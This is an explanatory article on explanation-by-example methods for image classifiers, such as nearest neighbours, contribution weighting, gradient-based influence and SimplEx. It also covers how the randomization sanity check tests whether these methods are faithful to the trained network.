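# Explaining image classifiers with similar training images: do nearest-neighbour methods depend on the trained network?

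## How an image classifier's decision is explained with similar training images

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as handwritten digits or kinds of animal. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why a particular picture got its label. One response is explanation by example, which gives the user the label along with a few similar pictures from the training set, the labelled images the network learned from. The implied reasoning is that a photograph counts as a cat because similar photographs in the training set were cats. Some researchers call this case-based or similarity-based explanation.

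Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compare explaining a decision with similar training images to the way people decide by recalling earlier experiences. They expect such explanations to suit users who know little about machine learning. But there are many methods for computing similarity, and some don't use the network at all. The images these methods select can be well matched, and even persuasive, without carrying any information about how the network chose its label.

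### From image to label

A computer stores an image I as a grid of numbers, one per pixel and colour. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across its input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums for each filter form a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps. The network also sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps by summarising neighbouring values. These steps turn the image into a single list of numbers, the feature vector x.

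*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network, a variant of which won a major recognition contest in 2012. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. Five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones (in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before) reduce these to 4,096 features. A final layer turns the features into scores for 1,000 categories. The network has 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images.

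It helps to cut such a network in two just before the last layer. Everything before the cut is an encoder, a function F that turns an image into its feature vector, x = F(I). *Looking in the mirror* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, uses the same division. What comes after the cut is a linear layer:

f(I) = xW + b

Here x holds the n penultimate activations, W is a table of weights with n rows and one column per class, and b holds one constant per class. The result is one score, or logit, per class. The logit for class c is x₁W₁c + x₂W₂c + … + xₙWₙc + b_c, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Networks usually then convert the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which preserves their order and so does not change the predicted class. The image affects the decision only through x.

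Training adjusts the filters, W and b together. The weights start as small random numbers. The training program takes a batch of labelled images, computes the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. After many repetitions, the network classifies well. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data end with different weights. Once training is over, the training images affect the network's predictions only through the weights. The network does not look them up to classify a new image, so deleting the whole training set would not change any prediction.

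### Searching the training set

Explanation by example adds a separate step that looks up similar training images. It usually uses k-nearest-neighbour search, which computes the distance from the query to every stored case and keeps the k closest. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, those k cases vote on the label, so they alone determine the output. A convolutional network produces its label without using this search.

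The most common distance is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the matching entries of two lists of numbers. It works for any two lists of equal length, so the same search can run on pixels or on feature vectors. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows five test images, each next to the training images whose feature vectors in the last hidden layer are closest to its own.

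Hanawa and colleagues give a definition that covers all such methods. A relevance metric R takes two image–label pairs and returns a number. Pair the test image with the label that the network predicted for it, and call this pair z_test. Score it against each pair z in the training set D, and show the winner:

example shown = argmax over z in D of R(z_test, z)

Nearest-neighbour search is the special case in which R is the negative squared distance. The test image is used with its predicted label, correct or not, because the aim is to explain the network's decision.

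Users often see several training images. The neighbour pool for an input is the set of the n highest-scoring training images. When n = 1, this is the definition above. A pool as large as the training set would be identical for every input, so comparing pools requires fixing n first.

The definition doesn't restrict R, so R can be a function of the pixels or, strictly, even a random number generator. The definition also covers examples used for reasons other than similarity. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, distinguish factual examples, which support the prediction, from counterfactual ones, which show how the input would have to change for the prediction to change. The similar images discussed here are factual examples.

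### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving similar old ones. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) narrowed 1,102 search results to 34 papers, describing 21 distinct systems that explained a neural network by pairing it with a case-retrieval system. The earliest date from 1999. A group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology estimated how much each input feature mattered to a network, for instance by setting the feature to zero and measuring how much the prediction changed, and used the estimates to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour search.

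Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself as the distance metric. For a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, they compared patients by the Euclidean distance between hidden-layer activations. People now do nearly the same with convolutional networks. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, instead varied the features of the query, recorded how the network's output changed, fitted a linear model to the results and used its coefficients to weight the search for similar cases. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, warned that the nearest neighbour on its own can make a poor explanation, partly because its relevance may not be clear to the user.

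Researchers who revived case-based explanation for deep networks mostly started afresh. Keane and Kenny found that recent papers seldom cited the older work, and that reviews tended to credit all of it to Caruana and colleagues. They also found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested whether cases make a model easier for people to interpret.

### A six read as a zero

Kenny and Keane (2019) also applied the method to convolutional networks in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. They trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified a test image of a 6 as a 0. Their search returned three training images that are labelled 0 but look rather like a 6.

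Keane and Kenny (2019) explain in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI) that labelling the 6 as a 0 was reasonable, even though the error looks egregious, because the training set contained zeros that look very like cursive sixes. Keane and colleagues later published a similar case, in which a 6 was read as a 1 and its nearest neighbour was a training image of a 1.

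This explanation is satisfying, but it combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that the three zeros were in the training set, which is true by construction. The second is that the network represents the misread 6 and the three zeros in similar ways. The search gives this some support because it ran on the network's own features. Kenny and Keane took a vector of 128 numbers from the first fully connected layer after the convolutions and compared images by each feature's estimated contribution to the predicted class. (Two more layers follow that vector in their network, so it comes from an earlier layer than x in f(I) = xW + b.) The third claim is that the zeros are why the network gets this 6 wrong. The search is no evidence for that, and testing it would take a different experiment, such as removing the zeros and training again.

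Kenny and Keane place their method closer to justification, which offers evidence for an output, than to transparency, which describes how the system produced it. But the caption to the same figure in their survey makes a stronger claim, attributing the error to the training images.

Suppose someone discards the network and keeps only its output, the label 0. They collect the several thousand MNIST images with this label and rank them by pixel distance to the misread 6. The top three will be the zeros whose pixels best match the 6, and they may well support the same explanation about misleading zeros in the training set. The search would return the same pictures for any classifier that labelled the image 0, including one that picked the label at random. Hanawa and colleagues include pixel-based metrics in their experiments only as naive baselines, because these metrics contain no information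 about the model.

Digits suit this kind of search because they are centred on a plain background. Convincing matches should be harder to find for photographs, where a small shift of the camera changes most of the pixels. But a user who finds the matches convincing can't tell from the pictures alone which search produced them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Writing about language processing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be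 the worst possible outcome in this case.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right can't measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people perform better doesn't measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The pixel search for the misread 6 could likewise be useful to someone while providing information only about the digits, not the model.

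Researchers have not settled on how to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a reasoning process directly and compare the explanation with it, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Definitions of faithfulness also differ somewhat. *Looking in the mirror* adopts a definition in which an explanation is faithful to the degree that it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the data. This is a looser requirement than reflecting the steps behind one particular output.

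Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will always depart from the model on some input. Their advice seems right for retrieved images, where three pictures stand in for a computation over thousands or millions of weights.

### Four questions about a retrieved image

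The general concern about whether explanations by example are faithful divides into more specific questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Pixel search retrieves similar images without using the network's weights. A common check for whether a method uses them is to replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the retrieved images change. Hanawa and colleagues treat passing this check as a minimal requirement. It is only minimal because a similarity metric can depend on the weights without depending on anything that matters for the decision.

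*Does the search use the last layer's weights?* A search over feature vectors depends on the encoder but not on W. Suppose one feature tracks the thickness of the pen stroke and has zero weight to every class, so it can't affect any logit. The search will still count a thick 0 and a thin 0 as far apart, and may pass over a training image that the last layer scores the same way as the query. Keane and colleagues observe that most methods search on activations alone, and for this reason they multiply the activations by the weights to the predicted class.

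*Is the explanation specific to this network?* If a second network, trained on the same digits from a different random start, retrieves the same three zeros for the misread 6, the images may reflect the data, or what any competent network learns about digits, and tell the user little about the first network in particular. It is unclear whether this is a fault. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind some tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that retrieves different images for two networks with identical predictions is unfaithful. They report the assumption without defending it, and it looks doubtful for neural networks, since different features can lead to the same labels.

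Every training image changed the weights a little, and similarity measured after training does not show which images affected the decision. The three zeros could lie very close to the misread 6 in feature space, and the network could still have misread it without them, because hundreds of other zeros had already put the boundary in the same place. Images of other digits could also have moved that boundary without resembling the 6 at all. Finding out whether the three zeros mattered requires retraining the network without them or reliably estimating what retraining would do.

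## Ways of measuring similarity inside the network

How much we can learn about the network from a retrieved image depends on what the search compares. Most relevance metrics turn each image into a list of numbers and score how alike two lists are. Hanawa and colleagues combine three kinds of list with three kinds of score to make nine metrics, and add five that compare gradients.

### Comparing two lists of numbers

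Write φ(I) for the list that stands for image I, q for the query and t for a training image. The three scores are:

Euclidean: R(q, t) = −‖φ(q) − φ(t)‖²

Dot product: R(q, t) = ⟨φ(q), φ(t)⟩

Cosine: R(q, t) = ⟨φ(q), φ(t)⟩ / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(t)‖)

The dot product ⟨u, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The norm ‖u‖ is the square root of ⟨u, u⟩, or the length of u when pictured as an arrow. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

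The simplest choice of φ is the pixels themselves, which requires no pass through the network. The usual alternative is the penultimate activations. The encoder has to process every training image once, but after that each query needs only one pass and one search. The stored features take up little space. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, storing 1,000 features for each of the 50,000 training images takes about 200 megabytes at four bytes per number.

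Another option is to join the activations of all the hidden layers into one list, but the layers can differ greatly in size. Hanawa and colleagues' small network for MNIST has six convolutional layers with 16 filters each, and only 16 penultimate activations. A layer with 16 filters produces 12,544 values if its maps keep the full 28 by 28 resolution. Unless the search rescales the layers, the early ones, whose maps still closely resemble the image, can outweigh the later ones in the comparison.

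The choice of layer and similarity score affects the results. In *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, Schneider (2023) averaged a network's output for an image with its outputs for the three nearest training images, giving the image's own output 88% of the weight. Schneider mainly wanted to improve accuracy, so the results bear only indirectly on explanation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, choosing neighbours by cosine similarity raised one network's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for Euclidean distance. In a second network, neighbours from the penultimate layer added 0.7 points, while neighbours from before the last block of layers added 1.9. Schneider's explanation is that a network with enough capacity ends up giving nearly the same output to all training images of a class, so its last stage can't discriminate well between them.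 If that's right, searching close to the output may easily find images of the right class but give little indication of which are most similar to the image being explained.

### A query near the boundary

A small example shows how the methods can disagree. The network has two penultimate activations, two classes, A and B, and no constants added to the logits. The weights are (2, 0) for class A and (0, 1.5) for class B. There is one query, q, and two training images, a and b.

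| Image | Activations | Logit for A | Logit for B | Predicted class | Contributions to predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | (2, 2) | 4 | 3 | A | (4, 0) |
| a | (3, 1) | 6 | 1.5 | A | (6, 0) |
| b | (2, 2.8) | 4 | 4.2 | B | (0, 4.2) |

Measured by activations, b is more similar to the query than a is. Its Euclidean distance from the query is 0.8, compared with 1.41 for a. Its cosine similarity is also higher (0.99 against 0.89), as is its dot product (9.6 against 8). But the network assigns the query to class A and b to class B. The query is close to the boundary, and raising its second activation by 0.8 lifts the logit for B above the logit for A.

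I wouldn't exactly call this retrieval wrong, because b is the closest image in the encoder's representation, and showing it would warn a user that the decision was narrow. But b is a strange image to offer as the reason for the label A.

### Contributions

Kenny and Keane's method, introduced in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, is called COLE, for Contributions Oriented Local Explanations. It replaces each activation with that activation's contribution to the predicted class:

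cᵢ(I) = xᵢWᵢₖ, where k is the class that the network predicts for I

The contributions plus the constant add up to the logit for class k. The search then computes the ordinary Euclidean distance between lists of contributions. In the example, this reverses the order, since a is now 2 away from the query q and b is 5.80 away. The second activation, which separated q from a, has zero weight for class A, so it no longer affects the distance between them.

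The class k can differ between the query and the training image, because each image's contributions are to its own predicted class. If the search used the weights to A for every image, b's contributions would be (4, 0), identical to the query's, and b would count as a perfect match even though the network classifies it as B. So in this example the method separates the classes only because it uses the network's predictions for the training images.

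Keane and colleagues say this weighting finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query and for which similar features were important. The neighbours tend to be in the same class, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, if the weights were instead (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B, the network would classify a query with activations (1.1, 1) as A, and the query's contributions would be (2.2, 1). A training image with activations (3, 1) would also be classified as A, but its contributions would be (6, 1), which is 3.8 away from the query's. A training image with activations (1, 1.1) would be classified as B, yet its contributions would be (1, 2.2), which is only 1.7 away. When the two classes use the same features with similar weights, an image just across the class boundary can still be the nearest neighbour.

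The method needs one multiplication per feature when a single linear layer follows the features. Kenny and Keane's networks had further layers between the features and the output, so no single weight connected a feature to the class. They instead estimated the contributions with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares activations with their values in a reference state (here, zero). It passes the difference in the output back through the layers, giving each feature a share. Two other attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, performed slightly worse in their tests on tabular data. These methods don't generally produce the same contributions, so in a deeper classifier the retrieved images also depend on which method the researcher picks.

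The computing time was still modest. On a laptop, Kenny and Keane computed contributions for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 features each, in about 110 minutes. Each new query then took less than 30 seconds to weight and less than 0.05 seconds to search.

### Gradients of the loss

Gradient-based metrics compare how two images would change the network in training. Let z be an image together with a label, and let g(z) be the gradient of its loss. The gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The query carries its predicted label, and each training image carries the label recorded in the dataset. The five metrics that Hanawa and colleagues examine are:

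Gradient dot product: ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

Gradient cosine: cos(g(z), g(z′))

Influence function: ⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩

Relative influence: cos(H^(−1/2)g(z), H^(−1/2)g(z′))

Fisher kernel: ⟨g(z), M⁻¹g(z′)⟩

A small training step on z′ moves the weights a short distance against g(z′), which lowers the loss on z by roughly the step size times the gradient dot product, ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩. A high score therefore means that a small training step on the training image would make the network more confident in the label it gave the query.

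The influence function instead estimates how much the loss on the query would rise if the network had been trained without the training image. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. It is needed because training on only the remaining images would lead to different weights. Researchers can check this approximation by retraining. Relative influence estimates the same effect but limits how much the image may change the loss overall, which amounts to taking a cosine. The Fisher kernel replaces H with M, the Fisher information matrix, a related table that measures how sensitive the network's probabilities are to its weights.

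Comparing gradients takes a lot of storage and computation. The largest network in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, MobileNetV2, had 2.2 million weights, so every gradient had 2.2 million entries. Storing one gradient for each CIFAR-10 training image would take about 440 gigabytes, over two thousand times as much as the 1,000 features per image above. H would have nearly five trillion entries, so researchers approximate it instead of writing it out in full. Even with an approximation, Hanawa and colleagues found the influence function and the Fisher kernel too slow to run on this network.

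For a linear classifier they also show what the gradient cosine consists of. The same algebra holds for the final layer of a deep network if the encoder is held fixed:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The second factor is the cosine between activations. In the first, r is the residual, the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. That entry is never positive and the others are never negative, so the residuals of two images with the same label have a cosine of at least zero. The cosine can be negative when the labels differ. This makes the top image more likely to have the predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network when they used the full gradient.

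In the two-feature example, suppose the dataset labels a as A and b as B. The residuals of q and a point in the same direction, and those of q and b point in opposite directions. The scores are 0.89 for a and −0.99 for b, so a ranks first. If the dataset instead labels b as A, the network misclassifies b, the score for b becomes 0.99, and b ranks first. The weights and images are the same in both cases. COLE would also rank the images the same way in both, because it uses the label the network predicts. A gradient-based metric can get the class right partly by using the dataset's labels, which matters to anyone who wants the examples to be about the network.

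Some methods do not use labels. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt existing ways of scoring training examples to networks that learn without labels, and explain how the network represents an image instead of its classification.

### Why dot products keep picking the same images

A dot product can be large because two arrows point the same way, or simply because one of them is very long. Suppose a training image t points in exactly the same direction as the query. By angle, no image could match better. Another image u still beats it whenever

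‖φ(t)‖ < ‖φ(u)‖ cos(φ(q), φ(u))

An image with norm 20 and a cosine of 0.1 to the query therefore scores higher than every image with a norm below 2. The example above shows a mild case of this. The dot product of q with itself is 8, but with b it is 9.6, so b would rank above q even if q were added to the training set. Under the Euclidean or cosine score, no image can score higher than an exact copy of the query.

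The influence function and the Fisher kernel share the gradient dot product's tendency to favour training images with large norms, because both are dot products of transformed gradients. Splitting H⁻¹ evenly between the two gradients turns the influence function into the dot product of H^(−1/2)g(z) and H^(−1/2)g(z′), and the Fisher kernel's M⁻¹ splits in the same way. Hanawa and colleagues examined the norms for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Very few training images had extremely large norms, but all three methods selected only those images. The same images came up for many different queries, regardless of class, so a user could be shown one photograph as the explanation for both a bird and an aeroplane.

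Gradient dot products favour images that the network finds hard or that someone has mislabelled, and an image that the network handles well has almost no chance of being shown. This is because the norm of the final-layer gradient is ‖r‖ × ‖x‖, and the residual r is large when the network gives the recorded label a low probability. In the example, the network gives image a's label a probability of 99%, so a's gradient is tiny. If the dataset records image b as an A, the gradient dot product for b is about 60 times that for a, although their cosines are 0.99 and 0.89.

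Cosine similarity removes the problem by dividing by the norms. Squared Euclidean distance contains the term ‖φ(t)‖², which grows faster than the dot product, so very long vectors end up far away. Hanawa and colleagues applied both fixes, and the fixed metrics generally retrieved more images of the right class. Their list already included two of these metrics, gradient cosine (the cosine version of the gradient dot product) and relative influence (the cosine version of the influence function).

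But the norm can be useful. If the final layer has no constants, doubling every penultimate activation doubles every logit and makes the network more confident, but cosine treats images that differ only in this way as identical. By contributions, q and a have a cosine of exactly 1, although the network gives class A a probability of 73% for q and 99% for a. Cosine therefore can't show whether a decision was borderline.

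### Rebuilding the query from several examples

The methods so far score each training image separately and show the winners. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, instead look for a group of images that together reproduce the query's features. Their method, SimplEx, takes a set of C examples, called the corpus, and finds the mixture

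x̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C

that comes closest to the query's activations x. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The examples with the largest weights are the explanation. The encoder processes the corpus once, and each query then requires a small optimisation over the C weights.

Because the final layer is linear, the weights that mix the activations also mix the logits, so the user can see how the predictions for the examples combine into the prediction for x̂. With a and b as the corpus, the best mixture for q is 34% a and 66% b. Its logits are 4.68 for A and 3.28 for B, so it gets the same label as the query, even though the network classifies b, its larger component, as B. Showing b alone would be puzzling, but the two images together show that the query lies between a clear A and a marginal B.

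The residual distance ‖x − x̂‖ (unrelated to the residual r above) measures how much of the query the mixture fails to reproduce, and here it is 0.39. A large residual distance is a sign that the corpus can't account for the query, whereas a nearest-neighbour search always returns something, however unlike the query it is. Crabbé and colleagues tested this on patient records. With a corpus of American prostate cancer patients, the residual distance picked out British patients more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods they compared it with.

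An experiment on MNIST measured how well a mixture of K images, drawn from a corpus of 1,000 training images, reproduced a test image's activations and logits. SimplEx was nearly exact, and its accuracy levelled off at about five images. Averages of the K nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse as K grew, since they had to include images that didn't fit. SimplEx chooses its weights to minimise the same error that the experiment measures, so we would expect it to do better. The result supports using the mixture as a summary of the features, but the experiment didn't test whether SimplEx's five images give people a better understanding than five neighbours.

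SimplEx can also trace the mixture back to pixels. It moves gradually from a baseline image, such as a black one, to each corpus image and adds up how much each pixel shifts the activations along the way. Crabbé and colleagues checked these scores by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels throughout a corpus of 500 digits. When they removed only a few pixels, SimplEx's selection damaged the reconstruction more than that of integrated gradients.

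The weight of an example depends on what else is in the corpus. If a copy of q were added, it would take all the weight from a and b. The best mixture also may not be unique, as Crabbé and colleagues point out. Different sets of images can sometimes reproduce the same activations equally well, and the optimiser then determines which set the user sees. The corpus doesn't have to come from the training set. A doctor could fill it with familiar patients, which may be easier to interpret, but the network would not have learned from those examples.

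### Newer retrieval methods

Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, want to avoid choosing a layer and a distance by hand. They borrow the idea of a backdoor, an attack in which someone trains a network to give a particular label whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For each query, their method goes through three steps:

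1. It searches for a trigger that hardly changes the network's output when added to the query. A penalty on small triggers rules out the trivial answer of adding nothing.
2. It gives the network an extra dummy class and fine-tunes it for one pass through the data. The query with the trigger should go to the dummy class. The query without the trigger, and the training images with or without it, should keep their own labels.
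3. It blends the trigger into every training image and ranks the images by the probability of the dummy class.

Fine-tuning the network to assign the query to a dummy class is supposed to change the network only around the query. The network then also assigns the dummy class to training images that it represents similarly, and these count as the neighbours.

I doubt that this avoids choosing a layer. In the main version, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tune only the final, fully connected layer. Their networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50, have just one such layer, so the score for the dummy class is a weighted sum of the altered image's penultimate activations. The method learns the weights for the comparison instead of fixing them in advance, but it still compares images at the penultimate layer, as is usual. It also ranks images with a modified network, and the fine-tuning uses the recorded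 labels of the training images.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The trigger is different for each query, so the activations of the altered training images can't be computed in advance. Each query needs its own trigger search of up to 300 steps, its own fine-tuning and another pass over the training set. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes, and they warn that a poorly designed trigger can spoil the results.

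Their best evidence comes from a test that used 200 training images as queries. They changed the brightness or added random noise, then checked whether the search still found the original. It did so more consistently than Euclidean or cosine search on penultimate activations, although all three failed when the changes were designed to fool the network. New images had no correct answer, so they used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to choose the best-matching set of neighbours. The two models chose the new method's set in 76.5% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. But the published prompt labels one of the three sets as coming from the "proposed method", which could easily bias the choice. The prompt also defines the best match as a visual one, so even a blind comparison would have measured plausibility.

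Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, also use contributions, but are concerned that features overlap, so adding up their effects can count the same information twice. They use oblique projection to isolate the part of a prediction that belongs to one feature and that the others can't account for. Searching with these contributions instead of raw activations raised the average share of neighbours from the same class from 65.4% to 71.3% on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They describe this evidence as preliminary. They compared their method only with raw activations, so contributions calculated without the projection might produce the same gain.

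*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) builds on COLE but returns to pixels. It makes a prototype P for each class by taking the median of every pixel over the class's training images. It then uses two attribution methods, LIME and SAGE, to find seven regions that matter for the class, and ranks the training images t of the predicted class by

L(t) = ‖M₁ ⊙ (t − P)‖² + … + ‖M₇ ⊙ (t − P)‖²

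Each mask M keeps the pixels in one region and sets the rest to zero, and the image with the lowest total ranks first. The query is not in this formula and only determines the predicted class, so if the masks are fixed for each class, every query classified as a 4 gets the same ranking. The retrieved images may be very good illustrations of what the network classifies as a 4, but they can't explain why it classified this particular image as one.

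### What goes into each score

The table lists the information each method uses to rank the training images. All of the methods start from pixels in some sense, so the first column counts only those that use pixel values directly in the comparison. Gradient-based metrics do this in part, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is calculated from the pixels beneath the filter. A "yes" means only that the method uses the information in its calculation; changing that information might not change the retrieved images much.

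| Method | Pixels | Encoder weights | Final-layer weights | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, cosine or dot product on pixels | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same scores on penultimate activations | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same scores on all hidden layers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Contributions (COLE) | No | Yes | Yes | Predicted, for both images |
| The five gradient-based metrics | In part | Yes | Yes | Predicted for the query, recorded for training images |
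| SimplEx | No | Yes | No | No |
| Targeted manifold manipulation | No | Yes | Yes, after fine-tuning | Recorded for training images, plus a label for the query |
| NObSP contributions | No | Yes | Yes | Predicted |
| Feature-guided neighbour selection | Yes | Only through the masks | Only through the masks | Predicted for the query, recorded for training images |

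## Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A researcher can test whether a relevance metric depends on what the network has learned by ranking the training images with the trained network, replacing the trained weights with random numbers, and ranking the images again. The query, the training images and the network's architecture stay the same. If the ranking doesn't change, it can't depend on anything the network learned in training.

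### A test for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for a different kind of explanation, the saliency map, which scores each pixel of an image by its importance to the prediction and displays the scores as a heat map. Researchers had often chosen between saliency methods by eye. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this is risky by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some of the saliency maps.

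They randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then also the layer below it, and so on until no trained weights were left. In the second, they randomized a single layer and kept the rest as trained, which shows how much a method depends on that layer. After each change they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly, gave clearly different maps. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, gave almost the same maps however many layers they randomized. A developer looking for a fault in a network would learn nothing about it from such a map.

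For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of each pixel's score. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels. When pixels were ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, the maps from the trained and randomized networks stayed similar, but when the sign was kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

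Gradient-times-input shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, while the pen strokes generally have positive or negative scores. The strokes therefore rank above the background in both the trained and random networks when pixels are ordered by the absolute value of their scores. If the sign is kept, the strokes are split between the two ends of the ranking. Random weights change which strokes go to which end, but a person looking at the heat map would still see the digit.

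The intermediate steps of the cascade also need some care. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomizing only the top layers leaves some activation statistics nearly unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a companion test that randomizes the data. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Unlike a network with random weights, the network trained on shuffled labels has learned something, but not how images relate to their true labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.

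### From heat maps to rankings

Hanawa and colleagues adapted the first of these tests to explanation by example. Their version compares orderings of the training set instead of orderings of pixels. For each test input, they score every training example with the trained network and sort the examples from most to least relevant. They do the same with a randomly initialised network, then compute the rank correlation between the two orderings:

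ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / (N(N² − 1))

Here N is the number of training examples, and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of example i in the two orderings. A metric that does not depend on the network gives the same ordering twice, so every dᵢ is 0 and ρ is 1. If the orderings are unrelated, ρ is close to 0.

The test is based on the argument that a trained network and a random one reach their outputs by different processes, so a faithful explanation should differ between them. To pass, a metric's results for the two networks must have a small correlation, but the definition gives no threshold.

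Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, TREC contains questions, and AGNews contains news articles. The remaining two, Vehicle and Segment, are tables with 18 and 19 measurements per row. For each dataset they trained at least one neural network and a logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. They then repeated the same procedure ten times:

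1. Train the model on a random subset of the training data, and draw 500 test inputs.
2. For each test input, score every example in that subset with the trained model and with the random one.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

The subsets were fairly small, with 5,500 images for MNIST, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 423 rows for Vehicle. The CIFAR-10 networks had first trained on the whole training set, because their accuracy dropped significantly without this step. They had therefore learned from many images that could never appear in the rankings.

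### Results for the 14 metrics

The table shows the average correlations for four of the datasets, leaving out minus signs. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 columns are for the small convolutional network, and the other two are for networks without convolutions. The verdicts are from Hanawa and colleagues and are based on all six datasets.

| Metric | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Vehicle | Segment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
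| Euclidean, pixels or raw inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Failed |
| Cosine, pixels or raw inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Failed |
| Dot product, pixels or raw inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Failed |
| Euclidean, penultimate activations | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.62 | Passed |
| Cosine, penultimate activations | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.60 | Passed |
| Dot product, penultimate activations | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Failed |
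| Euclidean, all hidden layers | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.78 | Failed |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.77 | Failed |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.72 | Failed |
| Influence function | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Passed |
| Relative influence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Passed |
| Fisher kernel | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Passed |
| Gradient dot product | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Passed |
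| Gradient cosine | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Passed |

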